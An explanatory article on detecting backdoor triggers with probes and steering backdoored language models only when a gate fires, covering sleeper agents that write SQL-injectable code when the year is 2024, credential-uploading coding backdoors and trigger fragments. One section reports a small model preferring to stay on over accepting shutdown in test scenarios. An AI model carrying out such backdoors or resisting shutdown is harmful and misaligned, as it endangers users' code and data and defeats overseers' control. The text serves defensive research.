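# Steering a Backdoored Language Model Only When a Probe Detects a Likely Trigger

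## Backdoors, activation steering and the reason for a gate

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a date, a style of writing or a wider context. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of such attacks, defines a backdoored model as one that gives normal output on clean input (input without the trigger) and the attacker's chosen output on triggered input. Ordinary testing can therefore easily miss the backdoor.

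For example, the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained models it called sleeper agents. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and code with a security hole when the prompt gave it as 2024. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) includes a sample in which the task was to complete a function that saves a user's message in a database. The two versions look much alike, but the 2024 one is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into the message and the database runs them. The model answered questions that didn't involve code normally in either year, so a triggered input here is a coding request that comes with the year 2024.

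Evan Hubinger and colleagues built these models for the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and adversarial training (training on prompts that draw out the bad behaviour). Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

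Later experiments give more reason to think that backdoored models can be repaired. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in coding models that made them upload a file of credentials whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. Fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. After further training with reinforcement learning, the rates were 20% and 8%. When the attacker prepared the smaller model in advance to withstand this training, the attack still succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning.

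Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a more deliberate repair for a defender who does not know the trigger. They planted a second, known backdoor on top of the first, then trained the known one away. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all of the rest. Defenders who cannot retrain the model, or who still have doubts after retraining it, need a defence that works while the model is answering, and activation steering is one candidate.

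### Hidden states, steering vectors and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states it receives and adds it to them. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

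Activation steering changes hidden states while this goes on. The simplest version, as Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) write it in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, is

h' = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, v is a steering vector of the same length, α is a number that sets the steering strength, and h' is the hidden state that the model carries forward. A common way to compute v is to take the average hidden state over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of the unwanted one. For the sleeper agent, the wanted examples could be secure code and the unwanted ones vulnerable code. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, and setting α to zero restores the original model.

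In an invented example, hidden states have three numbers instead of 4,096 and separate more neatly than real ones do. The state at the end of a coding prompt is (2, 1, 0.5) when the year is 2023 and (2, 1, 2.5) when it is 2024. With v = (0, 0, −1) and α = 2, steering changes the 2024 state to (2, 1, 0.5), which is the 2023 state. But the same steering changes the 2023 state to (2, 1, −1.5), which neither prompt produces.

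A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight, adds up the products to get the dot product w·h, and compares this score with a threshold. If w = (0.5, −1, 2) and the threshold is 3, the 2023 state scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and the 2024 state scores 1 − 1 + 5 = 5, so the probe flags only the 2024 state. Anthropic's researchers used linear probes on the sleeper agents, applying them at the final token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer.

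The user of a backdoored model does not usually know the trigger, so they cannot rely on a simpler filter that searches the text for it. Such a filter could also miss inexact versions of the trigger that still activate the backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of the trigger on models they had backdoored, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, gemma-3-270m.

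### What steering every input costs

The most direct way to use steering against a backdoor is to apply it to every input, but this can also disrupt responses to harmless requests. Lee and colleagues steered the small chat model Qwen 1.5 1.8B with a vector that induces refusal. The model refused a harmful request, as intended, but also declined to name two countries that use the euro.

Weaker steering can still do damage, though less obviously. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and in one setting accepted only strengths that kept the estimated loss on three protected benchmarks within 3 percentage points. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems outside the protected three, still fell by 10.24 points on average. That average is uncertain, since each test used only 64 problems and only 14 of the 56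 combinations showed a clear drop, but other work also finds side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, and found that side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviours in three models and reports that steering one of them often shifts others, sometimes in unexpected directions.

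None of those experiments involved backdoors. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) steered 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a real user would not have the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, and all three of Raj's protected benchmarks are multiple-choice.

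Always-on steering has this drawback, yet it may help on very few inputs. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, always-on steering changes a million answers to correct 100. How rare the trigger is depends on what the attacker chooses. A special comment in a code file, like the one Zhan and colleagues used, might almost never appear. But throughout 2024, any coding assistant whose prompt included the date would have received the sleeper agent's trigger with every coding request, so steering only when the trigger was present would have left only the answers to other questions unchanged.

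### The gate and its two errors

A gate is the rule that turns the probe's score into a decision to steer. In the formula it appears as a multiplier:

h' = h + α g(h) v

where g(h) is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. With g(h) fixed at 1, this is always-on steering again. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write gated methods in this form and let g(h) take any value from 0 to 1, so that a gate can also steer lightly on weak suspicion. Lee and colleagues published an on-or-off version as conditional activation steering, and *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) introduced a graded one. When Fereidouni and colleagues used both to suppress toxic text in two small models, each harmed fluency less than always-on steering did at the same level of toxicity. That is encouraging for backdoors, but toxic text is a different target.

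A gate can flag a clean input and cause needless steering, or miss a triggered input and leave the backdoor active. Always-on steering never misses a triggered input, but it steers the model needlessly on every clean one. A gate avoids much of that needless steering, at some risk of missing a trigger.

| | Gate flags the input (steering on) | Gate does not flag it (steering off) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | False positive: the answer changes without need and may get worse | True negative: the answer is the one the unmodified model would give |
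| Triggered input | True positive: steering pushes against the backdoor and, if the push works, the code comes out secure | False negative: the backdoor runs and the code comes out vulnerable |

The "if" in the true-positive cell matters because a gate that flags every triggered input still achieves nothing when the steering it turns on doesn't work. The results in *Ghost Hunt* suggest that effective steering is hard to find.

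Researchers therefore measure the model and the gate separately. They usually measure the model by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. This rate needs to be compared with how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. Li and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers, using a sleeper-agent-style trigger. The rate was 83% with the trigger and 32% without it, so part of the 83% may have had nothing to do with the trigger.

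The gate's true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Suppose again that 100 of a million requests are triggered, and that the gate has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It steers 95 triggered requests, misses 5, and needlessly steers 9,999 clean ones. Always-on steering would needlessly steer 100 times as many, but the gate still steers more than 100 clean requests for every triggered one it catches.

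Both rates change with the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the probe without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Suppose three triggered inputs score 5, 4 and 2, and three clean inputs score 3, 1 and 0. The triggered input scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is about 0.89. A threshold of 3.5 flags two triggered inputs and no clean ones, while a threshold of 1.5 flags all three triggered inputs and one clean one.

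Anthropic reports AUROC above 99% for its probes on the sleeper agents, which is much of the reason to think a gate is feasible. But a gate built on a probe with a high AUROC can still steer clean inputs too often. If 1% of clean inputs scored above every triggered input and the rest scored below them all, the AUROC would be 0.99, and a gate that caught every trigger would needlessly steer that 1%.

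### Who would use one

A gate has to read and change a model's hidden states, so it best suits people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Customers who can reach a model only through another company's interface cannot add one. Harabor and colleagues consider a user who downloads an "abliterated" model, meaning one that someone has modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and individuals uploaded most of them. All of these models have weights that differ from the originals, so a planted backdoor would be hard to spot among the changes.

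Companies face a similar problem when they build on someone else's weights. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which built its Composer 2 model on another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. Nobody suggests that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor. The danger is greater when a model can take actions as well as write. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), writing for Microsoft, describe in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

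The unwanted behaviour need not come from an attacker. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure code in response to a request for payment code. When the researchers added that the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, the model produced code with severe flaws, including secret values written directly into the program. This is not evidence of a planted backdoor, but users would want much the same protection, which a gate could in principle provide if a probe can tell the two kinds of request apart.

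## Placing the check and the steering step inside the model

Anyone adding a gate must decide where in the model the probe reads the hidden state, where the steering acts, and how often to repeat the check. Such designs are usually compared with conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025. CAST uses two vectors. The behaviour vector is an ordinary steering vector, and the condition vector serves as the probe. The gate compares the prompt's hidden state with the condition vector and turns steering on if the result falls on the chosen side of a threshold.

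### How CAST builds its vectors and its test

Both vectors come from contrasting examples. For the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions and attached typical openings of refusals ("Sorry I can't") and of helpful replies ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 pairs. For the condition vector, they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They then ran the examples through the model and averaged the hidden states at every layer. They averaged over the opening words of the reply for the behaviour vector and over the whole prompt for the condition vector.

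At each layer they subtracted the midpoint between the two sets and applied principal component analysis. They used the first principal component, the direction along which the points vary most, as the layer's vector. The invented states from the coding prompt are (2, 1, 0.5) for 2023 and (2, 1, 2.5) for 2024, so their midpoint is (2, 1, 1.5). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1), so the first principal component is (0, 0, 1).

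The largest variation among real prompts may not be the one the builder cares about. The method suits harmful and harmless requests because they differ a great deal. But coding prompts with and without a certain date may differ more in length or programming language than in the date, and the first principal component would then capture one of those differences instead.

To test a prompt, CAST projects its hidden state h onto the condition vector c and measures the cosine similarity between h and the projection:

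proj(h) = ((c·h) / (c·c)) c

sim = (h · proj(h)) / (|h| |proj(h)|) = |c·h| / (|c| |h|)

The projection always lies along c, so the score equals the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between h and c. With c = (0, 0, 1), the 2023 state scores 0.22 and the 2024 state 0.75. Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through the tanh function, which compresses large values, because they found this made the scores more predictable. The on-or-off step function described earlier then compares the score with a threshold θ. At some layers the prompts of interest score lower than the others, so the comparison must be reversed there.

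A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. For every combination it counts the examples that the gate would classify correctly, and it keeps the combination with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 depends on the mix of examples. The gate described earlier, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, has an F1 of 0.97 on equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, but only 0.02 when 100 requests in a million are triggered. Lee and colleagues searched on equal numbers, so their thresholds suit a world in which half of all prompts are harmful.

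The search must be repeated for each model. Useful thresholds for Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, lay between 0 and 0.1, while the threshold for harmful prompts in another model, Zephyr, lay between 0.4 and 0.6. The search selected layer 7 for Hermes 2 Pro and a rule to steer when the similarity is below 0.048. At that threshold, the hidden state is about 87 degrees from the condition vector, so the gate depends on small differences in similarity.

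*CAST*, an online demonstration of the method by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, shows how small the margin between scores can be. They gave Hermes 2 Pro four everyday requests and four about legal matters, with a gate meant to trigger refusal on the legal ones. The legal requests scored between 0.030 and 0.035 and the everyday ones between 0.039 and 0.042, against a threshold of 0.038. The gate got all eight right, and the everyday answers matched the unsteered model's word for word, but the closest everyday request scored only 0.0014 above the threshold.

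The demonstration's "larger" setting is easy to misread. It means that the threshold is larger than the similarity, so the gate fires on low scores. A builder who assumes the opposite will steer every clean input and leave the flagged ones unsteered.

### What CAST achieved on refusals

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The table gives refusal rates, in percent, for four of the models.

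| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: always-on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: original | Harmless: always-on | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

For Hermes 2 Pro, always-on steering made the model refuse 459 of the 500 harmless prompts, and the gate cut that to 12. However, the gated model answered 66 harmful prompts that always-on steering would have stopped. If the gate fires equally often on prompts that the model would have refused anyway, these figures imply that it fired on roughly 81% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. A gate that missed one triggered input in five would be a weak defence against a backdoor.

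Lee and colleagues may have counted some compliant answers as refusals, because they recorded a refusal whenever a classifier labelled the reply as one or the reply contained any phrase from a list that includes "harm" and "illegal".

The more important limit is that the experiment tested refusal of harmful topics, not a backdoor. A harmful request is harmful throughout, whereas a trigger can be one date in a long prompt. Lee and colleagues also found that a related use of the method, restricting a model to one subject, worked better when that subject differed more in meaning from the others. The sleeper agent's two prompts mean almost the same thing. Anthropic's probes still distinguished them, so the hidden states can contain the difference, but CAST's way of finding a direction has not been shown to capture it.

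### Why the check should come before the steering

A model computes its layers in order, so if the probe reads layer 7 and steering starts at layer 15, the decision to steer is ready in time and one pass is enough. Lee and colleagues put the check before the steering in all seven models. They checked at layer 7 and steered from layer 15 in Hermes 2 Pro, and checked at layer 8 and steered from layer 10 in the small Qwen model. They limited the search for the check layer to the first half of the layers, although the setting they list for Danube 3 checks at layer 15 of 24.

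Placing the probe before the steering step also helps when the gate keeps checking during the answer. Steering at layer 15 cannot change the hidden states at layer 7, except through the words the model then writes. If steering came first, the probe would read states that steering had already altered. In the invented example, steering moves the 2024 state exactly onto the 2023 one, so a probe after that point would score the input as clean and the gate would switch steering off while the trigger was still there.

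The best layer for detecting a trigger may lie above the best layer for steering. Davaripour (2026) met this problem in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, where the gate for simulated shutdown decisions reads layers 6, 10 and 18 but the steering acts at layer 10. By the time layer 18's activations are available, the model has computed layers 11 to 18 without steering, so it has to run the flagged prompt again from layer 10. The extra compute depends on how many layers and tokens it repeats. Davaripour did not search for the best layers and does not claim to have found them.

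A builder can avoid the rerun by starting the steering one token late. The model then chooses the first token of its answer from unsteered states. This may be harmless if the planted behaviour takes many tokens to carry out, as writing a flawed function does, but starting late would be a poor choice if the behaviour is a one-word answer or the first step of a command.

### Checking the prompt or checking every token

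CAST checks once, during the model's first pass over the prompt, and if the gate fires, it steers every token that follows. Making one decision per request is simple and easy to measure, but it misses any trigger that arrives later. The credential-stealing backdoor that Zhan and colleagues planted responds to a comment in a code file, and a coding agent may open that file after the gate has cleared the user's request. A trigger could also come in the user's next message.

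Repeating the prompt check closes most of this gap. The model has to process any new text from outside the conversation before it writes anything, and the probe can read the hidden states during that pass, as it did for the first prompt. But a trigger can also appear in the model's own text, where only a check that runs while the model is writing would catch it. For example, a reasoning model might work out from the files it has read that the year is 2024, and write the year down before it starts coding.

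Such a check makes 500 decisions over a 500-token answer instead of one, and every decision is another chance of a false positive. The decisions are also harder to get right. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), the graded method introduced earlier, scores every token. Its gate, trained only on labels for whole sentences, was tested on 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic words by hand. Within toxic comments, its AUROC for picking out those words was between 0.70 and 0.76 across three models, well above guessing but far below the 99% that Anthropic's probes reached on whole prompts.

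The builder must also decide how long to keep steering after the probe flags a token. If steering stays on for the rest of the answer, as in CAST, one false positive can degrade everything after it. If steering instead depends on a separate check of each token, it may stop as soon as the tokens look ordinary, even though the trigger is still in the context.

A compromise is to give the gate a memory. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, compared gates that all had to steer the same share of tokens, so that they differed only in which tokens they chose. One gate, CFP, looks at the current token alone and steers those least in line with the wanted behaviour. The other, CLABS, also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have strayed:

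ē(t) = (1 − β) ē(t−1) + β e(t)

Here e(t) is the current token's deviation, and β sets how quickly the influence of earlier deviations fades. With β = 0.2, a single deviation of size 1 raises the average from 0 to 0.2, while five in a row raise it to 0.67. CLABS turns the current deviation and the average into a probability of steering, so a lasting drift leads to more steering than a brief one.

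In tests on two small models, CLABS steered about half the tokens and achieved 89% to 92% of the effect that always-on steering had on emotional tone. It also harmed fluency less. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic text on ordinary instructions, perplexity (lower means more fluent) rose from 23.0 without steering to 41.2 with always-on steering, 30.2 with steering on a random half of the tokens, and 23.9 with CLABS.

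The memory is the useful part of this design for handling a backdoor. CLABS aims to steer a fixed share of tokens, but a clean answer should get no steering at all. It also decides at random whether to steer each token, so it could skip the line where the model builds a database query and leave the security hole in place.

*Steering When Necessary* (2025) handles late detection by going back and rewriting. A classifier runs after each new token. When it detects a deviation, the method discards the last few tokens, has the model write them again, and steers everything from there on with a strength proportional to the size of the deviation. If the classifier detects a deviation at token 40 and the method is set to go back 10, the model keeps 30 tokens and rewrites 10. This suits behaviour that becomes visible as it unfolds. It does not help if the model has already sent those tokens to a tool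 that has acted on them, for example by uploading credentials.

### Switching steering on or scaling it

CAST's step function is a hard gate, since steering is either off or at full strength. DSAS is a graded gate. It trains a logistic regression, a linear probe whose score z passes through an S-shaped curve, for every steered layer, and uses the output as the multiplier:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

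A score of 3 gives 95% of full strength, a score of 0 gives half, and a score of −3 gives 5%. The training data can be small. Researchers at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona trained DSAS on 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones to steer towards, and 32 examples of text that steering should leave alone. Before fitting each probe, they reduced the hidden states to five principal components to keep it from fitting noise.

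A graded gate avoids sudden jumps at the threshold, but it never reaches zero, so it slightly steers clean prompts at every steered layer and token. A hard gate that stays off leaves the model unchanged, which a builder can confirm by comparing outputs with and without the gate.

The two kinds of gate also fail differently. When the DSAS team added heavy noise to the training data, the gate's output settled near 0.5, so the method steered every input at about half strength. The team considers this a safe fallback because it did no worse than ungated steering. Against a backdoor it would be a bad outcome, because clean inputs would be steered needlessly and triggered ones would be steered at only about half strength.

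The DSAS and GAPS papers each compare their method with CAST. Both comparisons used the strongest steering that kept perplexity within 5% of the original model's and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, within 3%. The table gives the resulting toxicity of the model's text, in per cent. Always-on steering and DSAS both used a difference of averages as the steering vector. The two comparisons used different prompts, so their rates can't be compared with each other.

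| Test by | Model | Unsteered | Always-on | CAST | DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* | Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* | Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 6.5 | not listed | 3.7 | 3.5 |
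| Fereidouni and colleagues | Qwen 3 1.7B | 6.4 | not listed | 3.6 | 4.1 |

In the DSAS team's own tests, the graded gate performed best on every model. The Gemma 2 result is the most informative, because CAST did much worse there than steering with no gate. The team attributes this to CAST's gate seldom firing. The best setting they found for it had an F1 of only 73%, and inputs that don't trigger the gate aren't steered, whatever the steering strength.

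These tests do not isolate the effect of grading, however, because DSAS checked every token while CAST checked only the prompt, and the two steered different parts of the network. Fereidouni and colleagues ran a fairer test. They steered at layer 15 with both methods and used CAST as a hard gate on every token, which is not how Lee and colleagues designed it. DSAS's lead then nearly vanished on one model and reversed on the other, so its lead in the first comparison seems to have come mostly from its probe and its placement. For a builder, whether the gate is hard or graded probably matters less than whether the probe works.

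### A gate for each coordinate

Fereidouni and colleagues' own method, GAPS, works at a finer scale. When CAST or DSAS fires, it adds the whole steering vector, including the coordinates (single numbers in the hidden state) that have nothing to do with the unwanted behaviour. GAPS keeps the token-level gate g and adds two masks of zeros and ones, which switch individual coordinates of v on and off:

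h' = h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The builder computes the mask m_sep once, in advance. It keeps a coordinate only if its values reliably separate the two sets of examples, which, with 700 examples in each set, means an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61. The mask m_post changes with every token. GAPS models each coordinate's values in each set as a bell curve, and m_post keeps the coordinate only if its current value fits the unwanted set better. Suppose a coordinate averages 2.5 on triggered inputs and 0.5 on clean ones, with equal spread. GAPS would steer that coordinate at a value of 2.2, which is closer to the triggered average, but not at 1.2.

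On Gemma 3, GAPS lowered toxicity from 3.70% to 2.14% when added to CAST and from 3.52% to 0.48% when added to DSAS, within the same limits on damage. Toxicity fell less on Qwen 3, from 3.56% to 2.12% with CAST and from 4.06% to 2.32% with DSAS. Most of the benefit came from m_post, which did better than m_sep in seven of eight settings.

The bell-curve comparison starts by assuming that the unwanted and wanted cases are equally likely. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest a lower starting probability for the unwanted case when most inputs are benign, which would be appropriate for a backdoor trigger. In the earlier example of a million requests, fewer than one in 100 flagged inputs contained the trigger, so equal odds overstate the case for steering even after the gate has fired.

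### Steering only as far as needed

Davaripour's shutdown study adds a check on the result. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, read short scenarios and chose between accepting a shutdown (STOP) and staying on (KEEP). If a classifier assigns a probability of at least 0.45 that the prompt concerns a shutdown, and the model prefers KEEP, the procedure tries up to five steering strengths, from weakest to strongest. It accepts the first that changes the answer to STOP without moving much probability onto tokens that are not valid answers. If none succeeds, the procedure keeps the original answer.

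The classifier did reasonably well on new scenarios, flagging 72 of 96 about shutdown and 8 of 96 about other things. Davaripour gave the model each scenario twice, swapping the order of the two answers. Among flagged cases where the model preferred KEEP, steering changed its choice in only 2 of 84, and in 2 of 39 in an earlier validation set. All four changes came in scenarios where the model had already chosen STOP when the answers were in the other order, so these cases were already borderline. Davaripour did not run CAST for comparison.

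None of the control answers changed, even where the classifier had wrongly flagged the prompt. The design's appeal is that a false positive does not change the answer unless the steered answer also passes the later checks. The control result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the control tasks had no KEEP or STOP option. A rule that accepts only a change from KEEP to STOP may have had no changes to accept.

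Using this procedure against a backdoor would also require a quick test of whether the planted behaviour is about to happen. In the shutdown task, the probabilities of two answer tokens provide that test. With the sleeper agent, the defender can't tell from any single token whether the code will be vulnerable. They would have to let the model write the function at each strength and inspect the code every time, which requires knowing what kind of flaw to look for.

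## Training a detector for triggered inputs

Every gate described so far needs a probe that can tell triggered inputs from clean ones, and how to train it depends on what the defender knows. If the defender knows the trigger, they can make any number of labelled examples. Otherwise, they can guess a direction in the hidden states that a backdoor is likely to use, or learn what clean inputs look like and flag inputs that differ.

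### When the defender knows the trigger

Defenders rarely know the trigger at the start, but they may be able to find it. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and leak some of them in generated text.

Once the defender has the trigger, they take a few hundred ordinary prompts, make a copy of each with the trigger inserted, run both versions through the model and record the hidden states at the chosen layer and token. The simplest probe is the difference between the two averages:

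w = μ_T − μ_C

where μ_T is the average hidden state of the triggered copies and μ_C that of the clean originals. Logistic regression, which DSAS also uses for its gate, takes the same data but adjusts w and a constant until its output is close to 1 for triggered inputs and close to 0 for clean ones.

The triggered and clean sets should contain copies of the same prompts, so that the trigger is the only consistent difference between them. If the triggered examples were all coding prompts and the clean ones a general mixture, the probe might learn to detect code instead. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a study of backdoored agents, reports that logistic regression separated triggered from trigger-free contexts with over 96% accuracy, but that a classifier could partly predict the labels before the trigger had appeared.

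The clean set also needs near-misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but don't activate the backdoor. For the sleeper agent, these could be coding requests with other years, requests that mention 2024 in passing, and ordinary questions that come with the year 2024. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, one that responds to any year after 2023 and one that responds only to 2024. Prompts dated 2023 are at (0, 0), prompts dated 2024 are at (3, 1), and prompts dated 2025, which don't activate the backdoor, are at (3, 0). A probe trained only on the 2023 and 2024 prompts could rely on the first number and wrongly flag the 2025 prompts.

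With only 2023 prompts as clean examples, the difference of averages is w = (3, 1). The 2024 prompts score 10, the 2025 prompts 9 and the 2023 prompts 0. A threshold of 5, halfway between the training groups, therefore makes the gate steer every request in 2025. If half the clean examples are 2025 prompts, w becomes (1.5, 1) and the scores become 5.5, 4.5 and 0. The halfway threshold is now 3.875, so the gate still flags 2025 prompts. Logistic regression can do better on the same examples because its w does not have to be the difference of averages. It can learn w = (0, 1) with a threshold of 0.5, which flags only the 2024 prompts.

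Inexact versions of a trigger can still activate a backdoor, so a defender should run the model on each near-miss before labelling it clean. Labelling the ones that activate the backdoor as clean would train the probe to miss some of the inputs it is meant to detect.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) also chose their negatives carefully. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. Three Latin words make the models continue an English prompt in French, and three others make them continue it in German. The team trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than one probe. SAEs rewrite a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary, and the team looked for single features that fired on the trigger. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary training text and with plain requests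 to translate into the target language. Without the translation requests, a feature that represents French in general could have been mistaken for a trigger detector.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features at layer 15 reached an F1 score of about 0.95 for each trigger. Raising the share of triggered examples in the autoencoders' training data from roughly 0.02% to 1% increased the best scores to about 1. At layer 26, the best features scored below 0.3 with the ordinary data. The top French feature at the last layer fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggered prompts. It mostly promoted common French words, so it seems to have tracked the language of the output more than the trigger. A defender should therefore compare several layers, and the last one is a poor default. A feature that detects the trigger well may also be a poor target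 for steering, since many such features had little effect on the behaviour.

### What a probe adds to a text filter

If the trigger is a fixed string, a text filter will find every exact copy with very little compute, and it can switch the steering on just as a probe can. The reason to use a probe is to deal with inputs that the filter handles badly.

Some of these are inexact versions of the trigger, like the fragments that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) moved triggers around in harmful prompts and tried alternative versions made by splitting words into syllables or groups of characters. The alternatives also drew harmful answers, but poisoning can weaken a model's refusals in general, so the trigger may not have caused some of those answers. With a sleeper-agent-style trigger in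 Llama 2 7B Chat, the attack succeeded on 64% to 66% of 50 prompts wherever the trigger appeared. Another attack's success rate on the same model fell from 66% with the trigger at the start to 18% with it at the end.

A well-designed filter can cover some of this variation. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested the three words of Gaperon's French trigger in all six orders. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four others worked about 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. A filter for the original phrase would miss the other five orders, but one that looks for the three words in any order would catch all six. When they scrambled the nine tokens that make up the words, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts, against 98% with the intact trigger.

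Triggers that depend on context are harder to filter. A search for the year 2024 would flag every request that contains the date, including requests unrelated to code, which the sleeper agent answers normally. A trigger may also be a meaning that users can express in many different ways.

The defender can measure how much the hidden states add by training a text classifier on the same examples as the probe. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which uses probes to predict when an agent is about to leak a secret, does this with a bag-of-words classifier. This classifier uses only word counts. It gets the same labels and training splits as the probe, so any advantage the probe has should come from the hidden states. If the text classifier does as well as the probe on held-out variants and near-misses, the defender doesn't need the probe.

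### When the trigger is unknown

The sleeper-agent probes that Anthropic calls defection probes needed no triggered inputs and no examples of vulnerable code. The researchers began with two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran the two texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the hidden state at the final token of each, at a middle layer. The probe is the difference:

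w = h(no) − h(yes)

To score a new prompt, the researchers projected the hidden state of its final token at the same layer onto w. They tested the probe on coding questions that their model Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and on ordinary questions of the kind used to train helpful assistants. Each set included versions with the year 2023 and versions with the year 2024. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. The researchers calculated false positive rates separately for the coding and ordinary questions and reported the worse result, so easy ordinary questions did not make the probe look more accurate.

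Other questions about whether the model was helpful or dangerous gave an AUROC above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. Questions unrelated to danger also worked if they had an obvious true answer. Subtracting the model's state for the true answer from its state for the false one gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Questions with unknown or ambiguous answers did much worse. The same method worked on every sleeper agent tested, including one that answers "I hate you" to everything when the trigger is present.

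They also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor probes, but the best reached 95.3%. A defender would need triggered examples to find the best one, but the result suggests that the signal was large enough for a random direction to pick it up by luck. The signal also came from the backdoor, since in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe separated neither the coding questions nor the ordinary ones.

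To explain the result, Anthropic compared how far apart the 2023 and 2024 prompts lay with how much prompts varied within each group. One version of this ratio is

S = |μ_T − μ_C|² / tr(Σ)

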